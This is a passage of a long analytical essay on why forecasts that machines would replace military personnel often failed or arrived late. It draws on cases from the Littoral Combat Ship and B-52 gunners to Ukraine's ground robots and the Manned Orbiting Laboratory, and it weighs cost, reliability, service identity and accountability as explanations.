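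The Navy raised the core crew to 50 and added bunks before Freedom's first long deployment, to Singapore in 2013. Even then, government auditors found in 2014 that the crew slept only about six hours a day, against a Navy standard of eight. The sailors depended heavily on contractors for maintenance. The auditors also warned that each ship might cost as much per year to run as ships with much larger crews, or more.

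In 2016, after several breakdowns, the Navy combined the core crew and the specialists into a single crew of 70. It also gave most of the ships two crews to take turns at sea. That made 140 sailors per ship, not counting the helicopter detachment. This total is much closer to a frigate's single crew of 200 than the original figure of 40 was.

The Navy's estimate of the cost of operating and supporting the class over its lifetime rose from about $38 billion in 2011 to more than $60 billion by 2022. Auditors found that the Navy still relied too much on contractors. Work that automation was supposed to remove had moved ashore, and the Navy had begun to give some of it, such as routine maintenance, back to sailors.

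Crew size was only one of the ship's problems. One of its two designs had faulty transmissions, weapons arrived years late, and the Navy retired the first two ships in 2021, long before the end of their planned 25 years. Still, the enlarged crew and the helicopter detachment together came to fewer than 100 people, about half the number on a frigate. A forecast that fewer sailors would be at risk aboard would have come true, but a forecast of large savings would not.

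### When the machine is cheap enough to lose

The Global Hawk and the Littoral Combat Ship were expensive machines that people had to maintain and bring home. In *Looking back to look forward*, Schneider and Macdonald argue that autonomous weapons matter most when they reduce the financial cost or political risk of war. Range, speed and precision may win battles, but in their reading of history, lasting advantage went to states that could afford to keep fighting. They give the longbow as an example. A knight's equipment cost about £32 in the mid-thirteenth century, whereas an archer in the early fifteenth could buy a bow, arrows, sword and armour for £1 6s 8d, about a twenty-fourth as much.

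Reducing political risk and keeping the price low tend to conflict. A government that wants to avoid casualties and embarrassing mistakes will buy a drone with good sensors, a satellite link and a crew on the ground. This raises the price, and the pilot's work moves to the crew on the ground. A drone that costs very little can't have all this equipment, so its owner has to give up some control. Schneider and Macdonald think this may be acceptable in a large war that is already bloody, but dangerous in a limited one, where a single mistake could widen the conflict.

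They also warn against spending too much on helping a drone survive. Better sensors and defences make it more expensive, so its owner can afford fewer and has to protect them, perhaps even with crewed aircraft. The Reaper is too expensive to treat as expendable but too slow to escape attack. The Air Force lost 35 or more in the last few years, at roughly $30 million each, for a total of about $1 billion.

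An expendable machine removes several jobs, because nobody has to land it, repair it after a flight or rescue it. It can also be useful without doing a pilot's job well. Schneider and Macdonald would rather use cheap drones to exhaust an enemy's stock of missiles than build autonomous fighters for dogfights. If a defender fires a $2 million missile at a $50,000 drone, the defender spends 40 times as much as the attacker, even if the drone never reaches a target.

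Cheap drones don't necessarily save labour, though. An army that launched 5,000 small one-way drones a day, each occupying three people for 40 minutes, would need 10,000 hours of work a day, or 1,250 people on eight-hour shifts. If software could guide the drones well enough for one person to launch ten an hour, the same attacks would take 500 hours, or 63 people. That would cut the number of operators by 95 per cent, even though the price of each drone might hardly change.

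Expendable machines therefore save money, contrary to the usual pattern, once they are cheap enough to lose, but they reduce staffing only if they also need little guidance. Ukraine's small attack drones are cheap enough to lose, and perhaps so are the ground robots it uses to carry supplies forward, but it still needs many people to operate them. Lindsay (2024) adds in *The More Dismal Science* that both sides use drones to wear each other down, which has made the war more of a contest of endurance. An army in such a war has good reason to use the money it saves on each drone to launch more of them.

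## The view that the forecasts were early rather than wrong

Cheap drones have also made General Westmoreland's forecast of an automated battlefield credible again. By 2025 drones and artillery in Ukraine covered a zone reaching 20 to 25 kilometres from the forward troops, and Ukraine kept very little infantry at the front. Westmoreland described the battlefield fairly well, although he was wrong about the date by more than forty years.

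On this view, most forecasters correctly predicted the direction of change but misjudged how long it would take. Its supporters can fully accept the other explanations, which involve unreliable machines, protective officers, legal duties and relocated work, but they add that these obstacles gradually disappear. Even O'Hanlon, who had set out to challenge talk of a revolution, later decided he had been too cautious about robots.

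### The argument that pilots will become redundant

Pashakhanlou (2019), in *AI, autonomy, and airpower*, an article in the journal Defence Studies, makes the fullest case for the end of the military pilot. He defines a pilot as anyone trained to control an aircraft's flight, whether from a cockpit or from a distance, so moving the pilot to a control room in Nevada doesn't count. His argument goes roughly like this:

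1. Pilots are scarce, expensive and physically limited. Preparing one American fighter pilot to lead combat missions takes about five years and costs between $3 million and $11 million.
2. Machines have been taking over the pilot's tasks since the first autopilots of 1912, because they do them better.
3. Technology develops far faster than the human body and brain evolve, so machines will eventually outperform pilots in combat.
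4. An air force that keeps inferior pilots risks defeat. Governments will therefore switch, and pilots won't have the power to stop them.
5. Law and ethics won't prevent this. An aircraft that meets a difficult decision about a target can wait for instructions from a person, who need not be a pilot.

The third step shows that the gap is narrowing, but not how wide it still is. Pashakhanlou's evidence includes ALPHA, a program that beat a retired US Air Force colonel in all their simulated fights, and the X-47B. He says the X-47B touched down successfully on a carrier "every single time", but it diverted to an airfield on its third approach in July 2013.

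Some of his evidence counts against his forecast. He notes that American demand for drone pilots had risen steeply. These people are pilots by his own definition, so taking the pilot out of the aircraft had so far created more of the job he expects to disappear. He answers that one person will be able to direct a whole swarm of drones. In October 2016 the Pentagon launched 103 small drones that flew in formation and made some decisions collectively.

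The fourth step explains why obstacles that lasted for decades might give way quickly. An air force can keep an inferior arrangement for a long time in peace, when no enemy exploits it. Pashakhanlou compares the change to the nineteenth century, when other armies copied Prussia's use of railways and rifles after seeing what it could achieve.

### Wingmen for crewed fighters

Uncrewed wingmen are the closest thing to a test of this argument in the air. In April 2024 the US Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril to build competing prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A followed in October. Both are jets that largely fly themselves while a person gives them tasks. The Air Force planned to decide on production in fiscal 2026 and to buy 100 to 150 aircraft in the first batch.

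Other countries have similar aircraft. Turkey's Kızılelma hit a jet-powered target with an air-to-air missile in November 2025, shortly before Australia's MQ-28 did the same. China paraded several types through Beijing that September. Russia has the S-70, but in October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it.

Frank Kendall, then the secretary of the US Air Force, said in March 2023 that planners were assuming two uncrewed wingmen for each of 200 new fighters and 300 F-35s, or 1,000 wingmen in total. Two-thirds of that combined force would be uncrewed, twice the share that Congress asked for in 2000. The force would also include 500 crewed aircraft, and each of their pilots would have the extra task of directing two wingmen.

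Wingmen can still reduce the number of pilots if an air force buys fewer crewed fighters because of them. If a country would have bought 700 fighters without wingmen and buys 500 with them, the wingmen have removed 200 cockpits, but no pilot loses a job and the change doesn't appear in personnel figures. The US Air Force does expect a visible saving on the ground. It says wingmen will need far fewer support personnel than other aircraft, because it plans to keep them ready for war without flying them every day. It should be possible to check that forecast in a few years.

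Pashakhanlou would see an aircraft like this as a step toward one that needs no pilot nearby. The air forces buying uncrewed wingmen may eventually acquire such an aircraft, but they have designed the wingmen to accompany pilots and are also paying for new crewed fighters.

### Noah Smith and the infantryman

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, forecast in 2013 that the infantryman with a gun would become obsolete. In *The future of war is the future of society*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter Noahpinion, he judged the forecast "utterly vindicated".

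Smith's reasoning was economic. Guns had dominated warfare because they were cheap and ordinary people could use them with little training. Machines get cheaper, while soldiers get more expensive as wages rise, so an army of drones should eventually cost less than an army of people at any size. Critics told him in 2013 that drones would lack firepower and that jamming would defeat them. The critics were mostly wrong, and Smith, who admits he is no military expert, deserves credit.

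But his original forecast was more specific. The article said the drones of 2013 were really remote-control weapons, and predicted that "sometime in the next couple of decades" they would be able to fight people by themselves. That means by about 2033, so the forecast was still open when he called it vindicated. In the 2025 essay, he grants that people still pilot the drones, and that skilled operators are scarce enough to limit how many an army can use at once. The forecast had come true by then to the extent that remotely operated drones caused most of the casualties.

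The essay also quotes Michael Kofman, an analyst of the war, who observed that Ukrainian casualties had shifted from infantry towards drone operators and supply troops, so people who moved into those jobs were still in danger.

### Thirty thousand missions a month

Ukraine's ground robots support this view more strongly than Smith's essay could, because most of the growth in their use came after it. They are mostly low, remotely operated carts on wheels or tracks that take ammunition, food and water forward and bring wounded soldiers back. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) reports 7,511 of these missions in January 2026, 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August.

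Ukraine's ground drones completed 31,398 missions in October, Farrell (2026) reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The monthly total barely rose in November, to 31,769, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026), though one flat month may mean nothing. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says that by August the government had ordered more than 22,000 ground robots for the year, nearly twice the total for 2025.

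Much of the growth came from new users. The number of units reporting such missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months, according to Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*. If those counts cover the same units as the January and May mission totals, the average unit reported 64 missions in January and 61 in May. Some of the new units may already have had robots and only begun to report their missions because units earn points for each logged mission and can spend them on equipment. Specialists check the results, so the missions are probably real, but missions in the early months may be undercounted.

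In some units robots now do most of this work. They handle up to 90 per cent of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, according to Bidochko (2026) in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons to 300 in a year, and the brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations.

Compared with earlier cases, this is a great success. Ordinary units use the machines in large numbers, and a stated task that soldiers and drivers used to do is now normally done by machine. Of the six machines in the scored forecasts since 1945, only the ballistic missiles that replaced Britain's V-bombers reached this level of use.

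### Why this war weakens the usual obstacles

The army adopting these robots is badly short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026) reports in *'We don't have infantry'* that front-line units often have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have, and that in places no more than 12 fighters hold five to ten kilometres of front. Analysts put the total shortfall at 300,000.

Reliability matters less when the alternative is to send a person. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. His comrades sent seven robots to fetch him. Russian forces or the terrain destroyed the first six, and the seventh brought him out after a 64-kilometre trip. Nobody died in the six failures, but no army would accept that failure rate from a crewed ambulance.

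Infantry officers haven't protected the infantryman's job either. An officer with half the soldiers he needs has little reason to oppose using robots to carry supplies under fire. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands a unit of armed robots called NC13, told Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that he had led assault groups on foot until his battalion commander moved him to robots in 2024. Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commands the Third Army Corps, ordered the unit's expansion.

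Legal accountability is rarely an issue either, because delivering water to a trench involves no decision to use force. When a robot carries a machine gun, a person usually aims it from a control room.

These conditions support Pashakhanlou's argument that war forces armies to adopt what works, but they also limit how far it can be generalised. Bidochko thinks other parts of Ukraine's experience would transfer to other armies more readily than the labour savings. An army with enough soldiers, and with roads its lorries can use, would get much less from the same robots.

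Even in Ukraine, the change depends on conditions that an enemy might reverse. Noone (2026) reports in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* that Starlink satellite links let operators control robots for much longer than ordinary radio did. Russia is working with China on ways to block those links. Self-driving robots would solve the problem, but even the latest machine vision still fails on the churned-up ground.

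Ukraine is trying to reverse the same change on the Russian side. It says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The figure should be treated with caution, because the Ukrainian General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. But if the claim about supply runs is even partly right, a task that robots have taken over can return to humans.

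### Tasks taken over and soldiers released

The Third Army Corps has set the most ambitious target. In March 2026 Biletskyi argued that robots *could* replace up to a third of the infantry on the line of contact, according to Kohanets's *Ground Robots Could Replace One-Third of Troops*. By May this had become a plan to replace roughly 30 per cent of the infantry by the end of the year, according to Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it*. In June the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал gave the deadline as autumn in *НРК к осени должны заменить 30% людей на фронте* (2026). In September a Reuters report, published by The Jerusalem Post as *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*, gave the deadline as the end of the year again, but referred to front-line troops, who can include many who are not infantry.

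In November, a battalion commander in the corps estimated that robots handled about 80 per cent of its front-line logistics. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026) relays the figure from an interview with Hromadske, a Ukrainian broadcaster. This is the closest thing to a progress report, but it is one officer's estimate and measures the share of the work robots do, not the share of soldiers they have replaced.

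The difference between replacing posts and removing soldiers matters a great deal in an army with too few people. Suppose a brigade should have 1,000 soldiers at the front but has 600. Robots then take over work that would have needed 300 soldiers. The brigade can truthfully say that robots have replaced 30 per cent of its front-line posts, but all 600 soldiers are still at the front and 100 posts remain empty.

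It is also hard to say how many people's work a robot does. *Ukraine's Third Army Corps has evacuated 600 soldiers in one year* (Volynskyi, 2026) reports that in its first year the corps carried out more than 18,000 robot missions and moved 4,500 tonnes of cargo, or about 250 kilograms per mission. Soldiers carrying 25 kilograms at a time on foot would have needed about 180,000 trips, or 490 a day. Pickup trucks carrying a tonne each, as they might have before drones made the roads too dangerous, would have needed only 12 trips a day. So the robots replaced either hundreds of porters or about a dozen drivers, depending on what the army would have done without them.

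NC13's claim to have saved 6,000 lives has a similar problem. Zinkevych told Tucha that the number is a count of people replaced by robots on combat missions. Destroying a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, for example, and his unit sent two exploding robots instead. The same soldier could be counted many times, and most of the 6,000 would presumably have survived their missions. The robots spared people many dangerous journeys, which is a good reason to buy them, but the figure doesn't measure how many soldiers the army could do without.

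Figures for actual headcount are rare. Volodymyr Fokin, who commands the corps's 125th Brigade, said in June 2026 that its strength had grown by 234 per cent in seven months, according to Kyiv Post's *Can Ukraine reform its military while fighting the largest war in Europe* (2026). The brigade had more than tripled in size while setting up a ground robot unit. Fokin was rebuilding it almost from scratch, so the robots neither caused nor prevented the growth, but the case does show that a commander who can get both robots and people will take both.

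In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are logistics or evacuation and only 2 per cent are combat, Bidochko reports. Robots struggle with physical obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as infantry can, according to Reuters. But NC13 held one position for 45 days with a single robot armed with a machine gun, and Russian soldiers have surrendered to robots.

The corps used its robots heavily in Operation Vivaldi, its 2026 offensive near Lyman. *A Time to Reap* (Davlikanova, 2026) reports that they cleared 30 kilometres of routes in two nights, work that would have taken two companies of engineers a week under fire. But the operation also brought tanks and armoured vehicles back into the fighting. *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) calls it "a classic combined arms op, with a robotic twist". Axe puts the ground retaken at about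 88 square kilometres (34 square miles), while the corps claims 277, which is a reason for caution about the corps's reports on its own robots.

The people who run the robots are soldiers too. Reuters found NC13's operators using handheld controllers in a command centre, while mechanics prepared more vehicles in a workshop near the front. Kofman notes that operating ground robots takes more skill and training than operating other drones. Biletskyi says that infantry now performs a tenth of the tasks it did before drones became widespread, but he expects it to survive as a smaller, elite force.

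### The warning in *Ghost in the Machine*

*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 essay in the Texas National Security Review, accepts that better uncrewed weapons are worth having but objects to using them to justify having fewer soldiers.

The essay collects several forecasts, including Cone's for 2030. General Nick Carter, then head of Britain's armed forces, said in 2020 that a quarter of British troops could be robots within a decade. John Bassett, a former British intelligence analyst, predicted in 2017 that the US military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025, which turned out to be wrong by a wide margin.

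According to the essay, such forecasts can become self-fulfilling, because governments that believe them let their armies shrink. Since 2000 the British Army has shrunk from 109,600 soldiers to 76,950, and the Royal Air Force from 54,600 people to 31,940. The United States went from 1.5 million people on active duty in 2008 to 1.28 million in 2024, while its defence budget nearly doubled.

The essay compares military robots with the nuclear weapons of the 1950s. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to make up for a smaller army, and some people wanted the air force to absorb the army. General Matthew Ridgway, who had commanded in Korea, warned against trying to fight in "the cheap and easy way". By 1961 it was clear that nuclear weapons could neither deter small wars nor win them. The essay predicts that robots will disappoint in the same way. It argues that both sides escalate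 in a war for national survival, and that only large numbers of people can then hold ground and end the war.

The figures don't show that faith in robots caused the cuts. The essay reports that the American services missed their recruiting goals for 2023 by 41,000 people, partly because of poor conditions for military families. An army that can't find enough recruits will shrink regardless of what its generals think about robots. The analogy with nuclear weapons is also loose, because robots can do some of the work soldiers do, such as delivering ammunition to a trench, and nuclear weapons can't.

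Ukraine fits the warning, which weakens the optimists' case. It has more experience with military robots than any other country. The robots have made its shortage of soldiers less deadly, but it still needs hundreds of thousands more troops.

Someone who thinks replacement is likely can also oppose cutting troops in advance. Suppose that keeping 10,000 soldiers who turn out to be unnecessary costs £1 billion, and that lacking them in a war would do £5 billion of damage. A government should release them only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the robots will do their work. At 70 per cent it should keep the soldiers, even though it expects the robots to succeed. The essay makes a related point about experienced people, whom an army can't replace quickly.

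### When "early" becomes impossible to refute

In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions near Lyman with no soldiers alongside. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* describes robots with grenade launchers and anti-tank weapons. Russian drones stopped the assault. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, expects the defeat to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of such robots and "the next 28 might get through".

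Calling a forecast early is reasonable after one lost battle, because new weapons often fail at first and a single defeat is weak evidence about the next attempt. But people could say the same after the tenth defeat, or the fiftieth. If a success would count as proof that robots are replacing infantry, a long run of failures has to count as some evidence against it.

This difficulty is clearer in Pashakhanlou's article. He writes that social science needs falsifiable predictions and offers his own as a contribution. Yet he gives no date, says that the end of fighter pilots is unlikely to come soon, and holds that only rare and unforeseeable "black swan events" could reasonably stop it. If fighter pilots are still flying in 2060, a supporter can say that the time has not come or that something unforeseeable intervened.

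The longer a forecast goes unfulfilled, the less confident the forecaster should be. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that machines will eventually end a certain role, and thinks that if so, there is a 10 per cent chance of it happening in any given year. If the role still exists after thirty years, the forecaster's confidence should fall to about 14 per cent, because a correct forecast would have had only a 4 per cent chance of going unfulfilled for that long.

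A second forecaster is equally sure of the outcome but puts the yearly chance at 2 per cent. After the same thirty years, this person can still be 69 per cent confident that it will happen. "Early, not wrong" is therefore a reasonable defence for people who expected a long wait. Flade, who gave the Joint Strike Fighter's rival sixteen years, was not one of them. Someone who predicts "soon" and then explains after each disappointment that these things take time is replacing the first forecast with the second without admitting it.

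The yearly chance need not stay the same. If machines have improved a great deal, thirty years without the predicted change may be weak evidence about the next five. This is the best reply supporters of the view have, and recent progress in AI gives it some force. But they must then say what has changed and what should follow. They can do this for supply work in Ukraine, where robots became cheap, satellite links became reliable and soldiers became scarce, and the number of missions then quadrupled in ten months. Nobody has yet shown a comparable change for clearing trenches or ending the fighter pilot's role.

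The Third Army Corps has at least given its forecast a date, 31 December 2026. But nobody can score it unless the corps publishes how many soldiers it had at the front when it set the target and how many it has now. It would also have to say how many of the missing third went home or to other units, how many became robot operators, and how many were never there.

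## Cases that tell the explanations apart

In most of the failed forecasts, several obstacles were present at once. A fighter pilot does work that machines can't yet do reliably, serves in an air force run by pilots and decides whom to shoot. When that role survives, several explanations can claim credit. Roles where one obstacle was weak, and roles that ended, are more useful evidence. Each explanation predicts something different about them:

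- If unreliable machines kept people in a role, it should end soon after a machine can do its main task dependably.
- If the services protected their own roles, those with little prestige should go first.
- If law and command required an accountable person, the people who never decide to use force should be the easiest to replace.
- If the work moved elsewhere and saved little, roles should end where a machine needs few new people or saves a lot of money.
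- If the forecasts were only early, crews should shrink steadily over the decades.

If a role survives without an obstacle, something else can preserve it. The obstacle also isn't decisive if a role ends despite it, but neither result proves that the obstacle never matters.

### The spacecraft that lost its crew

In the 1960s the US Air Force made the opposite mistake and forecast that it would need people for a job that machines took over. The Manned Orbiting Laboratory was to be a 72-foot spacecraft in which two officers would circle the Earth for 30 days. Officially they would find out what military people could do in space, but their secret task was to photograph Soviet and Chinese weapons with a very large camera. The Department of Defense (1969) reminded Congress in classified letters that operating the camera automatically had not seemed feasible when President Johnson approved the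 programme in 1965.

The arguments for a crew were good. *Spies in Space* (Homer, 2019), a history published by the National Reconnaissance Office, describes a study which found that people who could look for gaps in the cloud would photograph 18 to 20 per cent more targets. A crew could also diagnose faults on the early flights. Michael Yarymovych, the technical director, warned in 1967 that "the absence of man increases the development risk", and doubted that an uncrewed system would ever be as reliable as a crewed one.

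The president's science advisers were less sure, and in August 1965 they persuaded the Air Force to develop an automatic version alongside the crewed one, so engineers spent the next few years automating the crew's tasks. Albert Crews, one of the pilots, saw pictures from the uncrewed satellites already in orbit and thought he probably wouldn't have a job.

By 1969 the estimated cost had doubled to about $3 billion, and the first crewed flight had slipped to 1972. The Pentagon's research director, John Foster, compared the two versions in a memo that forms part of the Department of the Air Force's *MOL Decision* (1969):

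| | With a crew | Without a crew |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of the best pictures | Comparable | Comparable |
| Earliest operational date | July 1972 | March 1973 |
| Development cost still to come | $1,295 million | $845–1,045 million |
| Cost of each launch | $130–140 million | $67–73 million |

Foster expected a crew to improve the average picture by 10 to 20 per cent and to photograph several times as many urgent targets. He still recommended the uncrewed version, which he called "less capable than a manned system" but able to do the essential job. His choice makes sense given the difference in price. Even if a crew photographed 20 per cent more targets on each flight, the uncrewed version would photograph about 60 per cent more per dollar spent on launches.

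The Pentagon cancelled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) on 10 June 1969, before anyone had flown in it. The program had cost $1.56 billion by then, according to the National Reconnaissance Office's *History of MOL*. Most of the military staff had new assignments within weeks, and seven of the fourteen remaining pilots became NASA astronauts. More than 13,000 contractor employees had to find other work.

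The forecast that people were necessary failed, but nobody showed that the machine was better. The Pentagon expected the machine to be somewhat worse but accepted it because it was much cheaper. This counts against the idea that a machine has to match people before it can replace them. It also limits what service identity can explain, because the White House and its budget office controlled the money, although the Air Force secretary called cancellation a "bitter pill" for the service.

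The outcome could easily have been different. Only about ten weeks earlier, the Pentagon had ordered the programme to proceed with crewed flights and put the automatic version on hold. According to The Space Review, the government had also cancelled Hexagon, the CIA's uncrewed satellite, and Richard Helms, the agency's director, had to ask President Nixon to reverse the decision. It is also much easier to abolish a role that nobody has yet performed than one with thousands of serving members.

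### Bomber crews from the B-29 to the B-21

American bombers provide a longer record of roles that service members did hold. The B-29 of the Second World War carried 11 to 13 people, including a flight engineer, a navigator, a radio operator and several gunners, according to the Army Air Corps Museum. The newest bomber, the B-21, will carry two pilots.

| Bomber | Entered service | Usual crew |
|---|---|---|
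| B-29 | 1944 | 11 to 13 |
| B-36 | 1948 | 15 |
| B-47 | 1951 | 3 |
| B-52 | 1955 | 6, then 5 from 1991, with 4 planned |
| B-1B | 1986 | 4 |
| B-2 | 1993 | 2 |
| B-21 | 2027 (planned) | 2 |

The decline in crew size was large but not steady. The B-52 arrived with a crew of six, four years after the B-47 flew with three, so crew size depended on the aircraft's size and mission as well as on the available technology.

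A self-tuning radio that the pilots could work from a control panel took over the **radio operator's** main task. *Project BIG EVA* (Scheer, 1955) describes the Air Force's tests of this radio. The first sets ran for only a few hours between failures. After the manufacturer improved them, the Air Force tried them in 12 B-36s and 15 B-47s and recorded 30 failures in about 2,780 flying hours. Scheer judged this reliable enough for service, although it implies roughly a 10 per cent chance of a failure on a ten-hour flight. The B-47 had no seat for a radio operator, so the Air Force had committed itself to doing without one before it had a dependable self-tuning radio. If the reliability view were right, the dependable radio should have come first. The designers were short of space, and a bomber can usually keep flying with a broken radio.

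The **tail gunner** lasted much longer, even though a machine did most of the aiming from the start. Once the B-52's radar had locked on to a fighter, the system "did everything but pull the trigger for you", according to a former gunner quoted in *The B-52 Gunners* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012). The gunner also used radar to watch the area behind the aircraft, helped other bombers keep formation and worked with the electronic warfare officer, who jammed enemy radars.

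The B-52 gunner's main task, defending the bomber against fighters, eventually lost most of its value. During the bombing of North Vietnam in December 1972, surface-to-air missiles shot down 15 B-52s, and a tail gun is useless against missiles. Gunners had two confirmed victories over fighters in that campaign, and no bomber gunner has had one since. The Air Force still kept the role for another 19 years. General George Butler abolished it in September 1991, citing the collapse of the Soviet threat and "very sharp budget cuts" (Redman, 2017, *The last B-52 gunner*). The decision removed 525 positions, and the Air Force offered the gunners retraining.

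When the Air Force removed the gunner from B-52 crews in 1991, it also deactivated the guns, so no machine took over the job. A forecast based on automatic gunsights would have put the end of the role in the 1950s. The service-identity view fits the case better, because the gunner was the only enlisted member of a crew of officers. But the gunner also decided whether to fire at a fighter, which makes the removal hard to square with the accountability view.

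The **navigator** also lost a main task, but the role survived by taking on others. The officer in charge of a new training programme explained in *Combat Systems Officers* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005) that "black boxes" could guide an aircraft from one point to another. The Air Force still had about 4,000 navigators. It began to train newcomers in electronic warfare and weapons as well as navigation, and called them combat systems officers.

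The B-52 is now going through a similar merger. The Air Force plans to combine the electronic warfare officer's job with a navigator's, and in 2024 it awarded a $34 million contract for the cockpit changes, according to ClearanceJobs' *The B-52 Future Cockpit Modernization and Crew Reduction* (2024). The crew will lose one seat, but people will still do most of that seat's work. Ware reports in *B-52, party of four* that new students are learning all three of the seats behind the pilots to prepare for a four-person crew.

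The B-21 is a good test of service identity because the Air Force could choose which crew members to keep. General Thomas Bussiere, who ran its bomber force, recommended one pilot and one weapon systems officer. Defense-Aerospace's *Air Force Reviews B-21 Crew Structure for Long Missions* reports his argument that the aircraft demanded skill in weapons, sensors and electronic warfare as well as flying. In July 2026 the Air Force chose two pilots instead. It will send selected weapons officers to pilot training to retain their experience.

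An air force that valued pilots above everyone else would probably also have chosen two pilots for the B-21, even though flying is among the most automated tasks in a modern bomber. But *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026) gives practical reasons for the choice. Bomber missions can last more than a day, and a second pilot lets one sleep while the other flies and adds a margin of safety. Trevithick also notes that the Air Force could have taught weapons officers to fly in an emergency, so prestige may have influenced who got the second seat. It can't explain why the bomber has two seats rather than six.

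### Who loads the gun

A tank loader lifts shells from a rack and pushes them into the gun. The loader doesn't choose targets and is often the most junior member of the crew. Both the accountability view and the service-identity view therefore predict that this role would be automated early.

The Soviet T-64 tank, which entered service in the 1960s, replaced the human loader with a mechanical one, reducing the crew from four to three. With one less person to protect, the designers could make the tank smaller and lighter for the same thickness of armour. An army with 12,000 trained crew members could also fill 4,000 of these tanks, instead of 3,000 four-person tanks. France, Japan and South Korea later adopted mechanical loaders too.

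The American M1 Abrams entered service in 1980 with a human loader and still has one. Supporters of the fourth crew member point out that a trained person loads quickly and doesn't jam. Soviet-designed tanks explode when hit mainly because their ammunition sits beneath the crew, although many supporters blame the mechanical loaders. Designers can put ammunition behind a blast door whether a person or a machine loads it.

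The other reasons concern the crew's work besides loading. Tank crews repair heavy tracks, take on fuel and ammunition, and guard their vehicle at night. If one person must be awake at all times over eight hours, each member of a four-person crew stands guard for two hours, compared with two hours and forty minutes in a three-person crew. If two must be awake, each person's share is four hours in the larger crew and five hours and twenty minutes in the smaller one. After a few weeks in the field, that lost sleep could matter more than a slightly faster rate of fire.

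The US Army now plans to give up the human loader as well. The next version of its Abrams tank, the M1E3, would have a mechanical loader, a remotely operated turret and a crew of three in the front of the hull, according to TWZ's *M1E3 Next Gen Abrams Tank Production Could Begin Next Year*. The tank in Ralph Peters's novel, one of the sources that Kott and Perconti scored, has much the same arrangement. The Army showed an early M1E3 prototype in Detroit in January 2026.

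The reliability of loading machines is still a concern. Grey Dynamics' *M1E3 Abrams* reports that an earlier experimental Abrams with a crew of three had trouble with its loading machine. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Army has warned that fitting one to the M1E3 may take extra time. But Soviet crews had relied on such machines for half a century by then, so unreliability may explain part of the American delay but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

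### Helicopters without successors

In December 2022 Japan decided to replace its army's attack and observation helicopters with drones. It called the helicopters "obsolete", according to C4ISRNET's *Japan to replace attack, observation helos with drone fleet* (2023). This is one of the clearest official decisions to replace crewed aircraft with uncrewed ones. It covers 50 Cobras, 12 Apaches and 37 OH-1 scouts, according to Australian Defence Magazine.

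Janes reported that the same defence programme called for fewer military personnel. Japan therefore had a reason to welcome machines that might need fewer people. It also planned to arm some of its other helicopters as a fallback. Those will need crews, which should leave work for some of the pilots.

The drones have been slow to arrive. Japan's fiscal 2026 budget provided for the first five of the larger type, and a dedicated unit is due by 2032, according to Army Recognition's *Why Japan replaces US-made Apache attack helicopters with drones*. So far, Japan has only decided to end the role of attack helicopter crews.

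The US Army made a similar choice in February 2024, when it cancelled the helicopter it was developing for armed scouting. It had spent about $2 billion, and neither of the competing prototypes had flown. The Army argued that the war in Ukraine had changed reconnaissance, and that drones and satellites could do more of it. But it had also cancelled the Comanche scout helicopter in 2004 and then started looking for another, so a cancellation doesn't prove that the role is gone for good. Crewed Apaches still do some of the scouting.

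The job cuts that followed looked much larger than they were. In September 2025 the Army announced that it would cut 6,500 active-duty aviation jobs over two years to shift towards drones. Army Times' *Army to cut 6500 active duty aviation jobs over next 2 years* (2025) put the aviation branch at about 30,000 soldiers, so the cut seemed to affect more than one in five. A Black Hawk pilot told Task & Purpose that junior pilots were hearing the message "we can replace you with robots".

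In January 2026 Major General Clair Gill, head of the aviation branch, said that most of the 6,500 positions were vacant. *Army Aviation Transforms with a Vision* (Morris, 2026) reports that the cuts affected about 100 commissioned officers, 200 warrant officers and 1,300 enlisted soldiers. That is 1,600 people, or roughly 5 per cent of the branch. At most 300 of them were pilots, because enlisted soldiers don't fly the Army's helicopters.

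The Army offered some of the displaced soldiers voluntary moves to other work. It also plans to train 2,000 soldiers, more than the cuts displaced, in a new speciality that combines operating and repairing drones. Few people lost a job, but the Army won't fill the vacant positions with new pilots and mechanics, so the workforce may end up smaller than it would have been.

### The cases compared

The table compares each case with four of the explanations. The entries are rough judgments, especially about what a military service wanted. There is no column for the view that the forecasts were merely early, because that view doesn't involve a separate obstacle.

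| Role | Dependable machine? | Did the service want people? | Did the person decide to use force? | Main gain from removal | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiting laboratory crew | Partly | Yes | No | Half the launch cost | Ended before the first flight |
| Bomber radio operator | Partly | Unclear | No | Space | Ended |
| B-52 gunner | None took over | Not by 1991 | Yes | 525 positions | Ended |
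| Bomber navigator | Yes | Yes, with new tasks | Sometimes | Small at first | Changed; no seat in the B-21 |
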